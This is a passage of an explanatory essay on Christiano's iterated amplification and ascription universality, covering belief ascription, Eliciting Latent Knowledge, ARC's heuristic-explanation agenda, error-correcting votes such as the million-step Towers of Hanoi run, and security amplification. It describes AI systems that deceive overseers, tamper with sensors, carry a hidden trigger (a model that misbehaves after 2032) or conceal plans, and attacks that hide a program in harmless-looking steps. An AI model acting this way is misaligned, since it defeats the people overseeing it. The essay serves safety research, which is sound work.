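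A judge can also be wrong. Christiano admits that we would rather have A[C] actually be better informed than merely have good reason to think it is, but he considers this unachievable. People worry about AI because they expect something bad to happen, so a method that removes the grounds for this expectation deals with the original problem, although bad things may still happen. The judge must also keep trusting A[C] after learning any nice fact about what A[C] and C believe, so the condition at least requires more than that the judge sees no danger now.

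A commenter noticed an awkward consequence. If the judge thinks of a random number and tells nobody, A can't know it, so A fails the test. In fact, A has to know every particular fact that the judge knows. The commenter suggested a weaker condition, in which the judge learns A's estimate and then checks whether further information changes the judge's own:

𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X]] = 𝔼[X | 𝔼¹[X], Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

The judge could then use private knowledge, as long as learning more about 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² made no difference.

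Someone replied with a counterexample. Suppose 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² both know two hard-to-estimate quantities, Z₀ = 10 and Z₁ = 30, and the judge knows neither. X is one of the two, and only the judge knows that it is Z₁. 𝔼¹ gives each equal probability, so it estimates X at 20. If the judge then learns that 𝔼²'s estimate of Z₁ is 30, the judge's own estimate of X becomes 30. So the weaker condition fails too, again because of a single fact that only the judge knows.

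We could tell A the random number, but a judge also has skills and background knowledge that nobody can write down. Trees of weak nodes give up some of what a person knows, so they can't be universal for a judge who still has all of it. We would have to evaluate such a tree from a similarly limited perspective and then decide whether that perspective is good enough, which is the question we started with.

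A commenter saw no reason to trust such a perspective. Christiano replied that you should be "pretty happy" to be convinced that you would expect an AI to do good *if you didn't know much chemistry*. The AI might cause a chemical disaster that a chemist could have foreseen, but overall you shouldn't expect a safety problem. He also said that needing this argument was a sign that the definition was deficient. He hoped for one that doesn't depend on a judge and deals directly with what makes a belief justified. Philosophers have long worked on that question, but he didn't think they had made enough progress for his purposes.

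### Prescribed beliefs, lookup tables and streetlights

Another commenter objected to ascribing beliefs to a computation at all. They had argued elsewhere that we can't in general deduce an agent's preferences from its behaviour, even with a bias towards simple explanations, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and mistakes. The same problem seemed to them to apply to beliefs, so that we would be prescribing a system's beliefs rather than discovering them unless we assumed something about how it is irrational.

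In Christiano's approach, A has to compete with all the reasonable candidates for C's beliefs, so there is no need to find the true ones. In another thread, he said that one may even attribute arbitrary fixed beliefs to a program that adds numbers, such as beliefs about which operations please God. This wouldn't make the program harder to dominate, since the judge has no reason to expect such beliefs to be accurate. C is hard to dominate only when it does real work that makes its beliefs accurate. This reply answers the worry about uniqueness, but it makes the approach depend more on what counts as "reasonable", because A could not compete if the method of attributing beliefs supplied the accuracy itself.

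*Nuances with ascription universality*, a forum post based partly on points that Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski made at a workshop, raises a different problem. It interprets the property as a kind of honesty, in which a system's stated beliefs contain as much information as any other beliefs we could read into it. A system that secretly plans to deceive its programmers fails this test, because they could learn something from its hidden planning that they couldn't learn from its answers. But suppose someone replaces the system with a lookup table of its answers. The table gives the same deceptive answers without planning, so anyone who examines only the table's internal workings may conclude that it is honest.

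No real AI system will be a giant table, but training could have a similar effect. In iterated amplification, the amplified team might do all the planning, and the trained model might then produce harmful answers without any internal reasoning that would reveal the harm.

The question *What is the connection between these two definitions of ascription universality?* offers a simpler counterexample to the honesty reading. A streetlight that switches on when it gets dark "believes" that it is dark whenever it is on. It is perfectly honest because it hides nothing, but it would be useless as an overseer. Unlike honesty, which concerns one system, domination compares two and tells us something about how capable a tree is. Honesty and domination are still connected, because if A's answers dominate every set of beliefs that we could read into *A itself*, then A keeps back no useful knowledge.

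Christiano thought the honesty version differed from his own but was probably the better approach in the long run. Geoffrey Irving, his colleague at OpenAI, had been calling a similar property "belief closure". Christiano replied that the lookup table is easy to dominate because it does no work, and that we should be interested in the training process that produced it. If C is the whole training process, A must know whatever the process knew when it filled in the table, including any plan to deceive.

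This solves the problem with the table but makes A's task much larger. A network that answers a question in a second may have taken months to train, and the n in the tree's budget of kn now has to include those months. In practice, even tools that reveal everything inside the finished network would not be enough, because A would also need to see what happened during training.

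## Which kinds of reasoning are hardest for a tree to match

A constant overhead is plausible only if a tree can find out what a rival program knows without doing much more work than the program did. The difficulty depends on how the program reasons. Christiano works through four kinds of rival in an appendix to *Towards formalizing universality* that he describes as extremely informal.

Three of the hardest kinds of reasoning come from the same kind of search that produced the image-labelling program. The search finds a program, f, that correctly answers a set of historical questions, and f then answers new ones. The tree can examine f and the historical questions, and has to work out what knowledge f contains.

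### Deduction from learned axioms

In the easiest case, f has a list of axioms and makes a few deductions from them and the facts in the question. The axioms might include the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eye is more likely to twitch when he is lying. If Bob's eye twitches as he claims to hold an ace, f concludes that he probably doesn't have one.

Nodes can repeat these deductions on the historical questions, one step each, and check how often they lead to the right answer. Suppose there are 40 yes-or-no questions and the deductions answer all of them correctly. A list that was no better than guessing would have one chance in 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, of doing this. So even if the tree starts out giving the axioms one chance in a billion, the odds in their favor should rise to about 1,100 to 1. The starting figure has to be low because the search may have tried a huge number of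 lists, and a few bad ones will succeed by luck. The tree can then apply the axioms to a new question and reach every conclusion that f reaches.

This could still go wrong. The axioms might involve concepts that nobody in the tree has, and then the tree would trust a conclusion without knowing what it meant. The record also covers only certain questions. If Bob twitches only when the stakes are low, and all the historical questions had low stakes, then "the axioms are true" and "the axioms are true at low stakes" fit the record equally well, and the tree can prefer the first only because it is simpler.

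### Alice, Bob and the atoms

Alternatively, f might answer questions by simulation. It sets up a physical situation, uses a model of the dynamics to compute what will happen, and reads the answer off the result. The tree can test the model on past events, just as it tested the axioms, but it can trust the model without knowing everything the model implies.

Christiano's extreme example is a program f that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. An accurate simulation determines whether Alice is about to leave, and perhaps whether Bob is lying, but it represents only atoms. Christiano assumes for the sake of argument that some reasonable method ascribes beliefs about Alice and Bob to this program. The tree then has to recover those beliefs.

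To connect a low-level description to familiar facts, the tree needs a proposed rule, called a bridging hypothesis. For example, the rule might be that one group of atoms is Alice's hand and another is a mug. If a recording shows Alice lifting the mug, both groups should rise together. The rule should also fit what everyone knows about mugs, such as that they don't pass through tables. A rule that fits many such facts is probably correct, and the tree can apply it to moments that nobody recorded.

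Christiano hopes that finding the bridge is not much harder than finding the physics was. If f answers questions about people, it must already turn atoms into some facts about people, so it contains part of the bridge. This argument is convincing for facts close to the questions f has answered, but less so for other facts. If all the historical questions were about the temperature of the room, f would only need to average the energy of the atoms, and nothing in it would help anyone tell whether Bob was lying.

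### The largest determinant

Christiano's most elaborate example is a system whose reasoning would seem alien to most people. To forecast, say, whether the stock market will rise today, it finds the square matrix (a table of numbers) with the largest determinant possible under certain constraints. Its forecast is the entry in the top left corner.

A small matrix shows how the method works. Each statement has a row and a column in the same position, and each entry is the probability that the row's statement and the column's statement are both true. Here the first statement is "the market rises today", which has an unknown probability p, and the second is "today is a trading day", which is certain. The top row is then p, p and the bottom row is p, 1. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. In this case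 it is p − p², which is largest when p is ½, so with no other information f forecasts a 50% chance of a rise.

Now we add the statement "the central bank cuts interest rates today", which has an unknown probability q, and suppose that a cut always makes the market rise. The probability of both a cut and a rise is then q.

| | Market rises | Trading day | Rate cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rises | p | p | q |
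| Trading day | p | 1 | q |
| Rate cut | q | q | q |

The determinant is q × (p − q) × (1 − p). These factors are the probabilities of a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and no rise. They add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is ⅓. The method therefore sets q to ⅓ and p to ⅔, and f forecasts a 67% chance of a rise.

In such a small example, we can see that the method sensibly spreads probability evenly over the cases that remain open. Large matrices can't be interpreted so simply, and one can satisfy all the constraints without matching any possible set of probabilities.

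The matrix inside f also has no labels. The tree can easily learn from the record that the number in the corner is a good forecast. But the matrix also encodes a one-in-three probability of a rate cut, which f never outputs. To dominate f, the tree has to discover that the third row is about rate cuts and decide whether to trust it.

This requires another bridging hypothesis, here a set of labels. In our example, a tax cut that always lifted the market would fit the third row just as well, so the tree would have to check which days f imposes the constraint on. A larger matrix would have more constraints to check.

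Suppose the tree finds labels under which all of f's constraints express known facts. Christiano compares two explanations of f's success. In one, the labels account for the constraints, and maximizing the determinant gives good forecasts as a separate fact. In the other, the real world tends to have a large determinant under these labels, which accounts for both the constraints and the good forecasts. A reasoner who prefers simple explanations should favour the second if it is shorter. If it were 20 bits shorter, it would start out about a million times more probable. The tree would then have grounds to trust the whole matrix, including the figure for rate cuts.

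Christiano hopes that the combined explanation is simpler exactly when we would believe the labels on reflection. He called this discussion speculative and had no formal account of Bayesian reasoning to apply to it.

### Past success instead of a proof

Christiano doesn't think a universal reasoner can depend on having a proof that f works before it relies on f. The tree would have to find the proof as well as f, and the proof might be much harder to find. A proof that people could follow might also be much longer than f, so the tree would have to be larger even if it had a perfect search. And he doesn't expect every good method to have a clean argument in its favour. He chose the matrix method partly because there is an argument for it, but if it worked well in practice, that would still be largely an empirical fact.

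He therefore wants the tree to infer that a method is reliable from its past success, much as doctors prescribe a drug that did well in trials even if nobody knows how it works. But trials that measured only blood pressure provide no evidence about the drug's effect on the liver. Similarly, f's record covers only its forecasts, so the tree needs the bridging hypothesis to trust everything else in the matrix.

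A method doesn't need a long track record if there is a good reason to expect it to work. Programmers often trust new code after modest testing because they know why it should work. In Christiano's last case, an AI system contains a process f that designs a better reasoning process g. The system may likewise start using g with little or no testing.

Here the tree can catch up in two stages. It first learns the information in f, including any reasons to expect g to work. It then has to learn the information in g, which is the original problem again, except that the tree can now use what it learned from f. This fails if f contains no such reasons. For example, if f tried a million designs and kept the one with the highest score, the tree learns only that g scored well, and g remains opaque.

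This is why Christiano was tentatively optimistic about agents that design other agents, and "much more worried" about opaque computations that "just work". The tree can follow a designer's reasons, but when a search has kept a program only because it scored well, the tree has to reconstruct the information the program uses from the outside, relying on the speculative argument about labels.

### What it costs to understand a program

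Even if the tree can always catch up, doing so may take too much work. The commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* who thought that a tree would have to reverse-engineer a Ramanujan-like theorem-proving AI didn't see why Christiano assumed that this would be quick. The work could easily grow faster than linearly with the computation needed to run the program, and perhaps faster than any polynomial. The tree would have to disentangle convoluted algorithms, and it might need new theory to explain why they work. In this case, it might first need a good account of logical uncertainty, which is about how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or refuted. It would then have to notice that the AI uses a rough version of that account to decide which proofs to try.

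Cryptography supports the objection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is a 2026 overview by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after this exchange. According to the overview, most cryptographers believe that one can scramble any program so thoroughly that no polynomial-time observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program outputs for each input. For a program like that, no constant overhead would be enough. Christiano could reply that a method of ascribing beliefs isn't reasonable if the method itself does the hard work of unscrambling the program. The tree might then satisfy the definition, but it would still know less than whoever wrote the program.

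Matching a program doesn't always take much effort, since even a beginner can understand one that plays chess by trying every move. But a single constant k has to cover every program.

The same commenter pointed out a different puzzle that would arise if overseers could easily understand the network. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each of which slightly improves its score. If the overseers understood everything the network was doing, they would in effect be programming it by hand in small steps, and ordinary programming might be much more efficient. So either iterated amplification has less to do with machine learning than it appears, or training has to go beyond small local steps, or the overseers have to manage without full understanding.

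Someone suggested in reply a fallback for filtered HCH, a version of the tree that screens out problematic computations. The tree could label as problematic any computation it can't understand within its budget of kn, and accept only the rest. Safety would then no longer depend on the tree being able to understand every computation within that budget. The person who suggested this did not think Christiano was arguing for it.

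The fallback gives up every method that works for reasons the tree can't discover within its limit on consultations. Suppose that understanding a certain kind of program takes n² consultations when running it takes n. With a limit of 1,000n, the tree could accept such programs up to n = 1,000 and would have to reject larger ones. It could keep the chess program but might lose the network that translates French, which a less cautious competitor would continue to use.

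### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano's later research came to centre on the problem of opaque methods. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A neural network, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people choose the actions whose forecast video looks good. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video then looks fine, but the predictor could hardly have forecast it correctly without somehow representing the tampering. The task is to make the predictor report the information it has, including what the video does not show.

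An obvious approach is to add a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on situations so simple that they are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator finds the part of the predictor that represents the diamond and reports what it finds.
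- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that.

The direct translator and the human simulator disagree only when the video would fool a person. The direct translator relies on a correct bridging hypothesis, and Christiano and colleagues call the problem of finding one "ontology identification".

Christiano and colleagues ask whether amplification would solve this. They assume the best case, in which honest AI assistants help people do science much faster and explain their results. People could then understand many more ways of tampering and train the reporter on them. But they would improve their picture of the world only through changes that someone understands, while gradient descent makes any change that improves the predictions. In some fields, gradient descent may be far more efficient. For instance, a more powerful successor to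 AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that could explain *why* a protein folds as it does. If so, the vault's AI could exploit a fact about transistors that the assistants had not discovered within their budget.

This is essentially the commenter's objection about overhead. In 2019, Christiano hoped the overhead would be constant. Two years later, he and his co-authors thought it could plausibly be too large to be practical, and they ruled out a solution based on amplification alone for that reason. They did not claim to have proved this, and they allowed that someone might still show that groups of people can learn anything gradient descent can learn.

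A finished network might also be easier to interpret than to discover. In the report's analogy, aliens simulating our universe give us their code, a computer to run it on, and a program that turns the results into video. Working out the code might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but we might match it to everyday life in a few years, because the right correspondence would "click into place".

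This resembles Christiano's earlier hope about bridging hypotheses, but the report also gives a reason to doubt that simplicity would pick out the right one. The length of the human simulator depends only on how complicated human thinking is, while the direct translator gets longer with every layer between the predictor's concepts and ours. For example, if the predictor models the world as fields, the translator has to connect fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects. With enough layers, the human simulator is simpler than the direct translator, even though it is the wrong reporter. The same could happen with the labels for the matrix.

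ARC's *ELK prize results* describes other ways that contestants proposed to favour the direct translator. One was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator ignores most of that state. But a bad reporter can pass this test by using the state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the video.

### Explaining a network instead of sampling it

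In 2021, Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven. A direct translator's answers follow this pattern because something inside the predictor does, perhaps two strongly connected neurons. A human simulator's answers follow it because the simulator searches for a consistent story. If training could distinguish these reasons, it could favor the direct translator, which is the honest reporter.

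This idea led to ARC's work on heuristic explanations, which account for a network's behaviour from its internal workings but need not be rigorous proofs. ARC has since dropped most of the report's other approaches, but in 2025 it still described the report as the source of its overall agenda.

The 2026 overview gives a rule for such explanations, which is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Suppose we want to know how many of the numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, and 520 of the 1,000 random numbers we check do. Someone who relies on sampling would estimate 52%. Someone following the rule would start from the argument that even and odd counts should be equally common and that knowing the answer for one number doesn't help predict it for another. They would then correct only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives about 50.000002%.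 If that turns out to be wrong, there should be some further structure that explains why, and the estimate has to account for it.

This stricter rule is close to the opposite of what Christiano wanted from the tree in 2019, when it was supposed to infer a program's reliability from its past success. ARC justifies the rule in its overview on the grounds that gradient descent has optimized a network to look good to us, and possibly to fool us. The world that the network deals with has not been optimized this way, so researchers may still use samples to learn about it. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) describes a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No sample of its earlier behaviour would reveal the problem, but an analysis of its internals might.

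The clearest results so far are for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. For a simple type of these networks, ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently, on average over such networks, than running the network on samples. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for these networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes. A trained network contains structure that an estimate has to take into account, and according to the overview, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. Some trained networks might be as unreadable as a scrambled program, so ARC plans to watch the training process and record each new structure as it appears. Work on detecting when a network produces a good answer for the wrong reasons is mostly on hold because nobody has turned the idea into a precise conjecture.

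*Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, from a series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, raises the problem that an explanation of limited size might leave out a network's hidden plan to misbehave later. Such an explanation should concentrate on whatever makes the network perform well, and the plan contributes nothing to performance in training. The explanation would somehow have to cover such plans without also covering every other detail irrelevant to performance. Someone who had returned to ARC replied that its answers to most such questions were much clearer in 2026 than a year earlier.

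Christiano returned to run ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the programme as resting on two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. This is the same question about constant overhead, except that gradient descent would search for the explanations instead of a tree of people. He takes some encouragement from the history of mathematics, in which people have reliably explained the patterns they found, but he puts the chance that the second bet is right at less than 50%. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

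## Errors, attacks and unwanted optimization in large trees

Most of the arguments so far assume that the person at every node does their small job correctly. But people misread numbers and lose their place, and in a tree of a billion consultations there are a billion chances for this to happen. If mistakes accumulate faster than the tree can catch them, a larger tree will give worse answers than a smaller one, however clever Hugh is.

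### Outvoting independent errors

Suppose a task has N steps that must all be right, and each step independently goes wrong with probability ε. The chance of finishing without an error is (1 − ε)^N. If each step goes wrong 1% of the time, the chance of an error-free run is about 37% for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 steps. For a million steps, it is less than 1 in 10^4,000.

The usual remedy is to put the same question to several copies and compare their answers. One efficient rule is to keep asking until one answer leads by k votes. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and take any run of votes that ends with the right one ahead by k. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa, we get a run in which the wrong answer wins. The original run has k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 − ε)/ε)^k times as probable as its mirror image. This is true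 of every such run, so it also gives the odds that the right answer wins. The chance that the vote goes wrong is therefore

1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε)^k)

With ε = 0.01, each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99.

| Lead required (k) | Average votes per step | Chance that a step goes wrong | Chance of a million steps without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 in 100 | Practically zero |
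| 2 | 2.0 | 1 in 9,802 | Practically zero |
| 3 | 3.1 | 1 in 970,300 | 36% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

So a task can become about 99 times longer for each extra vote of lead, with no loss of reliability. Even if nodes are wrong 40% of the time, a lead of 40 votes, which takes about 200 votes per step, gives a better than 90% chance of completing a million steps without error. At an error rate of 50%, voting doesn't help, and above that it makes the results worse.

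A tree can sometimes give the right answer even when one of its nodes is wrong. In the chess tree, a node that asks about thirty possible moves needs only one correct yes to conclude that White wins. But if none of the moves wins, a single false yes makes the node's conclusion wrong, and with an error rate of 1% this will happen about 26% of the time.

How much work voting adds to a tree depends on whether the voters share replies to their sub-questions. If each voter sends its own sub-questions to a fresh set of copies, three votes per question triple the work at each level and multiply the total by 59,049 over ten levels. If all the voters on a question share one set of replies, the total work only triples. But they can share replies only if they agree on how to split the question, so they may need to vote on the split first.

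### A million moves without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied this voting rule to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 disks. In tests earlier that year, the best language models reliably solved puzzles of up to five or six disks on their own, but their success rate fell to zero on larger ones.

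In the experiment, every move was the job of fresh calls to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each call received the position of the disks, the previous move and a short strategy:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move the smallest disk clockwise to the next peg.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

The call returned a move and the new position. Once one reply was three votes ahead of every other, the system accepted it and passed the new position to the next call.

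The system also threw away replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were signs of confused reasoning. About one in 1,000 short replies was wrong, compared with about one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens. In one long reply, the model treated the second disk on a peg as free to move. It therefore found three legal moves when the strategy should have left only one, and went back and forth until it reached the length limit.

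The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. Each move needed at least three votes, so this took more than three million calls. By the formula above, an error rate of one in 1,000 gives only a 35% chance of a perfect run with a lead of two, but a 99.9% chance with a lead of three. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost for s steps grows in proportion to s × ln s, only slightly faster than the number of steps. They also estimate that using this small model saved them thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

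The voting worked because the steps were small. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves, with a 1% chance of error on each move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, and the system would need an enormous number of calls before any correct reply gained a lead. Meyerson and colleagues show that the computation needed grows exponentially with the number of steps in each call. This is an advantage of dividing work finely that a single long-lived thinker doesn't have.

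However, the task was unusually well suited to voting. The researchers knew the right move at every step, so they could measure the error rate before the full run. Each step had exactly one correct answer, so a program could compare the replies symbol by symbol. Each call also needed only the position of the disks and the previous move. If we asked a thousand physicists what to try next, probably no two would answer in the same words, and a vote would discard the best idea if only one of them had it.

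The strategy also came from the prompt. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which is finding a plan, from execution, which is following it, and they deliberately tested only execution. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, they had some calls propose ways to split each problem and others vote on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model found the splits itself, which is a small step towards insight, but arithmetic textbooks already explain how to split a multiplication. The paper leaves open whether some important problems can't be split into small enough steps, or would take too much computation to split.

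### Mistakes that every copy makes

Move 10,241 in the Hanoi run needed 18 votes. The third peg held eleven disks, with disk 14 at the bottom and disk 2 on top. Some replies read the list of disks from the wrong end, mistook disk 14 for the top one and moved disk 13 onto it. By luck, these replies described the resulting position in two different ways, so the votes for this illegal move were split, and the right answer eventually won.

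If errors had been fully independent, we would expect the first two votes to both be wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues included long replies and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding such replies removed some of these shared errors, which the researchers consider the main benefit of discarding them.

More votes cannot correct a mistake that most copies make. Suppose 60% of copies get a misleading question wrong. If we require a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins 77% of the time, and with a lead of ten it wins 98% of the time. If only one question in 10,000 is like this, a task with a million steps contains about 100 such questions.

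Ideal copies of Hugh are the extreme case, because exact copies who read the same page will all give the same answer, which makes voting pointless. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question or using different models for different roles. A tree could similarly use different people, but it would then have to rely on all of them, and people also share many fallacies.

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to AI safety was doomed, and listed among the possible reasons errors that amplification might make worse. A commenter compared iterated amplification with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. In both programs, fixed rules decide who has won, and the network in training can't influence them. Hugh, by contrast, sees only part of the problem and relies on replies from the model he is helping to train. The commenter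 proposed letting AlphaZero's network influence the judge of the game, to find out whether training would become unstable. The experiment would address a weakness in the voting argument, which assumes that an error in one round doesn't make errors in the next more likely.

### Attacks on a person and attacks on a tree

Voting can also protect against bad behaviour if it is rare and random. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. He thought a tree of 1.1 billion days might get from no calculus to general relativity, and about 1,100 copies in that tree would feel the urge. Suppose that three copies work on each question and the majority decides. At least two of the three would then have to feel the urge together, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion for each question, or about one in 300 for the whole tree. Christiano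 calls the problem of building a dependable group from mostly dependable members "reliability amplification", and he thinks it is probably solvable.

A message that persuades Hugh to sabotage the project is different, because it will persuade all three copies. Christiano calls this an attack, meaning any sequence of messages that makes a person stop behaving "corrigibly". A corrigible person or AI system is honest and helpful, and lets the people it works for correct it. Security amplification is the problem of combining such people into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them.

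He plans to split every message until each piece is too simple to contain an attack. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the complexity of questions too simple to split further. If kᴬ is larger than k₀, the tree can break a dangerous message into harmless pieces, so attacking the whole tree requires a message more complex than kᴬ. A tree built from such trees would be even harder to attack.

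This requires a measure of complexity. Christiano suggests

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

where µ(Q) is the probability that a well-meaning person, asked for a random question, would come up with Q. If we use logarithms to base 2, the complexity is in bits, and each extra bit makes a question half as probable. The person may choose in many ways, for example by typing random characters or by thinking of an event in their life. But half the time, they think of a random question, imagine the tree answering it, and pick one of the sub-questions that come up.

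Because of this last method, a sub-question Q′ that comes up often must have a fairly high probability. If every question has N sub-questions, and Q₁, Q₂ and so on are all the questions that lead to Q′, then

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The 2 is there because the person uses this method half the time, and the N because they then pick one of N sub-questions.

For example, someone who wants to know whether an event helped cause the Great Depression will ask when it happened, and so will someone who wants to know whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. The person who receives "When did it happen?" can't tell which of these questions they are helping to answer.

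Suppose a node splits a 40-bit question into 16 sub-questions. The table gives the maximum complexity of a sub-question, depending on how many equally probable questions lead to it.

| Questions that lead to the same sub-question | Information lost about the original | Highest possible complexity of the sub-question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 45 bits |
| 32 | 5 bits | 40 bits |
| 64 | 6 bits | 39 bits |
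| 1,024 | 10 bits | 35 bits |

Since 2N = 32 = 2⁵, a sub-question is guaranteed to be simpler than the original only if it leaves out more than about 5 bits. A node that passes on everything it has read therefore gives the nodes below it no protection. Christiano was certain that this was not the right definition of complexity and expected someone to find a better one, so the figure of 5 bits matters less than the idea that splitting a question protects people by withholding information.

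The plan also depends on simple questions being safe, and Christiano thought people could test this. A person who invents a question every 30 seconds produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. He guessed that people deliberately looking for attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would, so a dedicated team could do the equivalent of checking 100 million random questions. He would be surprised if such a team found an attack that worked on a careful, well-briefed reader.

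He felt "pretty safe" relying on there being no attack among 10⁸ random questions and "pretty unsafe" with 10³⁰, and did not know where between them attacks would start to appear. These numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. Each character of ordinary English adds roughly one bit, so 27 bits is a question of four or five words and 100 bits is one of about seventeen. Christiano's confidence therefore covers much less than a page of text. His test also gives little information about questions slightly beyond its range. Among 100 million random questions, we would expect to meet a 20-bit attack about 95 times but would probably never meet a 30-bit one.

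### Safety that depends on the whole picture

A node may need the same information to do its job that makes an attack possible. Christiano accepted this trade-off for skills such as translation. Wei Dai won the largest share of the prize money, $5,000, for arguing that corrigibility might be lost in the same way.

A helpful person has to understand the request, respect the user's values and keep the user in control. Few people could explain how they balance these things, and a node that sees five words of the request can't balance them. If Wei Dai is right, narrow questions protect each person from manipulation but also prevent them from using much of the judgment they were consulted for.

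The tree could try to learn good conduct from people outside it, but Wei Dai thought the same problem would arise with them. If they see large amounts of material from the tree, some of it might corrupt them, and the tree would then learn a corrupted idea of helpfulness. But people who see only small pieces can't pass on what they know.

Christiano again treated such misunderstandings as a lack of competence. In his view, an agent is corrigible if it helps as well as it can, however competent it is. Wei Dai later wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by "corrigible". Christiano called the criticism a reasonable response to what he had published, and a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work.

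Wei Dai still expected trouble before the tree became good at understanding people. A tree at roughly human level in other respects would either have to refuse every request that required understanding the user well or make many more mistakes than a human assistant. Christiano did not expect such a system to be substantially more dangerous than a human assistant, because understanding the user is only one of many things that affect how dangerous an assistant is. He also thought it might understand people just as well by the time it reached human level. His definition answers the worry that the tree would turn against its user, but not the worry that it would be less useful than a system whose nodes can read the whole request.

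### A harmful program made of harmless lines

The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 for arguing that protecting every node might not protect the tree. Christiano's scheme for splitting questions uses pointers, so a tree that follows it can run any program. eric_langlois worried that an attacker could hide a program in a question and make the tree run it.

For example, suppose someone asks the tree to process an application by following a long manual. One line is "If box 3 is empty, write 1 in box 4 and go to line 12." Hugh would follow this line without hesitation, and every other line is just as harmless. But a long enough manual of this kind can describe any computation, so whoever wrote it has chosen what the tree computes, even though no copy of Hugh has read anything that would tempt him to misbehave.

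Attackers do something similar to real software. In return-oriented programming, an attacker who can't add code makes a program run fragments of its existing code in an order that does what the attacker wants. eric_langlois also pointed out that systems can often run any program even though nobody designed them to. *Surprisingly Turing-Complete*, a collection of such cases, concludes that it is hard to write a useful system that can't do this.

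William Saunders added that the narrow views might make things worse. A person who saw the whole manual might notice that it had little to do with the application, but a person who sees only one line cannot. Narrow views may therefore make the tree as a whole less secure, even though they make each node more secure.

The ability to run any program becomes dangerous when the tree runs an attacker's program while appearing to answer a different question, and somebody trusts the result. It is harmless when someone asks what a program prints and the tree runs it to find out. eric_langlois gives a good reason to expect that any useful tree has inputs that cause the dangerous behavior, but he doesn't show how hard they would be to find. Christiano later made a similar point in *Towards formalizing universality*, writing that a team might behave badly on exotic inputs even if it shelters its individual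 members from them, and that the tree might need additional security measures.

### Ideas that spread through the tree

A tree can also go wrong without an attacker. Christiano saw two ways a group of well-meaning people might end up pursuing something none of them wants.

Ideas compete inside the tree. Suppose people who read a certain phrase tend to repeat it in the sub-questions they write. If each reader passes it on to an average of 0.9 people, it will soon die out. If the average is 1.1, a single occurrence will lead to nearly 14,000 copies at the bottom after 100 levels. When each person asks ten sub-questions, an average of 1.1 means repeating the phrase in only 11% of them. A billion consultations also give such a phrase many chances to arise by accident. The phrases that survive will be the ones people tend to repeat, whether or not they are true or useful. Christiano feared that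 such patterns might become powerful agents with their own goals.

Voting doesn't stop this, because every voter reads the same phrase. Christiano still thought reliability and security amplification would probably solve the problem if designers applied them to groups as well as individuals. He said the biggest gap was a lack of tools for analysing what happens in such a group, and that the subject seemed "pretty complicated and confusing" to him.

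People disagree about how serious the problem is. One critic of such plans argues that selection works regardless of what people intend. In an economy, for example, profitable habits spread even if nobody understands why they are profitable. The critic expects the same in HCH, since its nodes are people or imitations of people. A defender of such plans answered that most mistakes a person might make in a tree don't contribute to any large-scale pursuit of a goal. The defender added that the designers don't need that person to be especially wise or creative, only to help build a process that responds sensibly to evidence. This is plausible for a tree that does routine work, but a tree that has to match any reasoning would need a great deal of creativity from somewhere.

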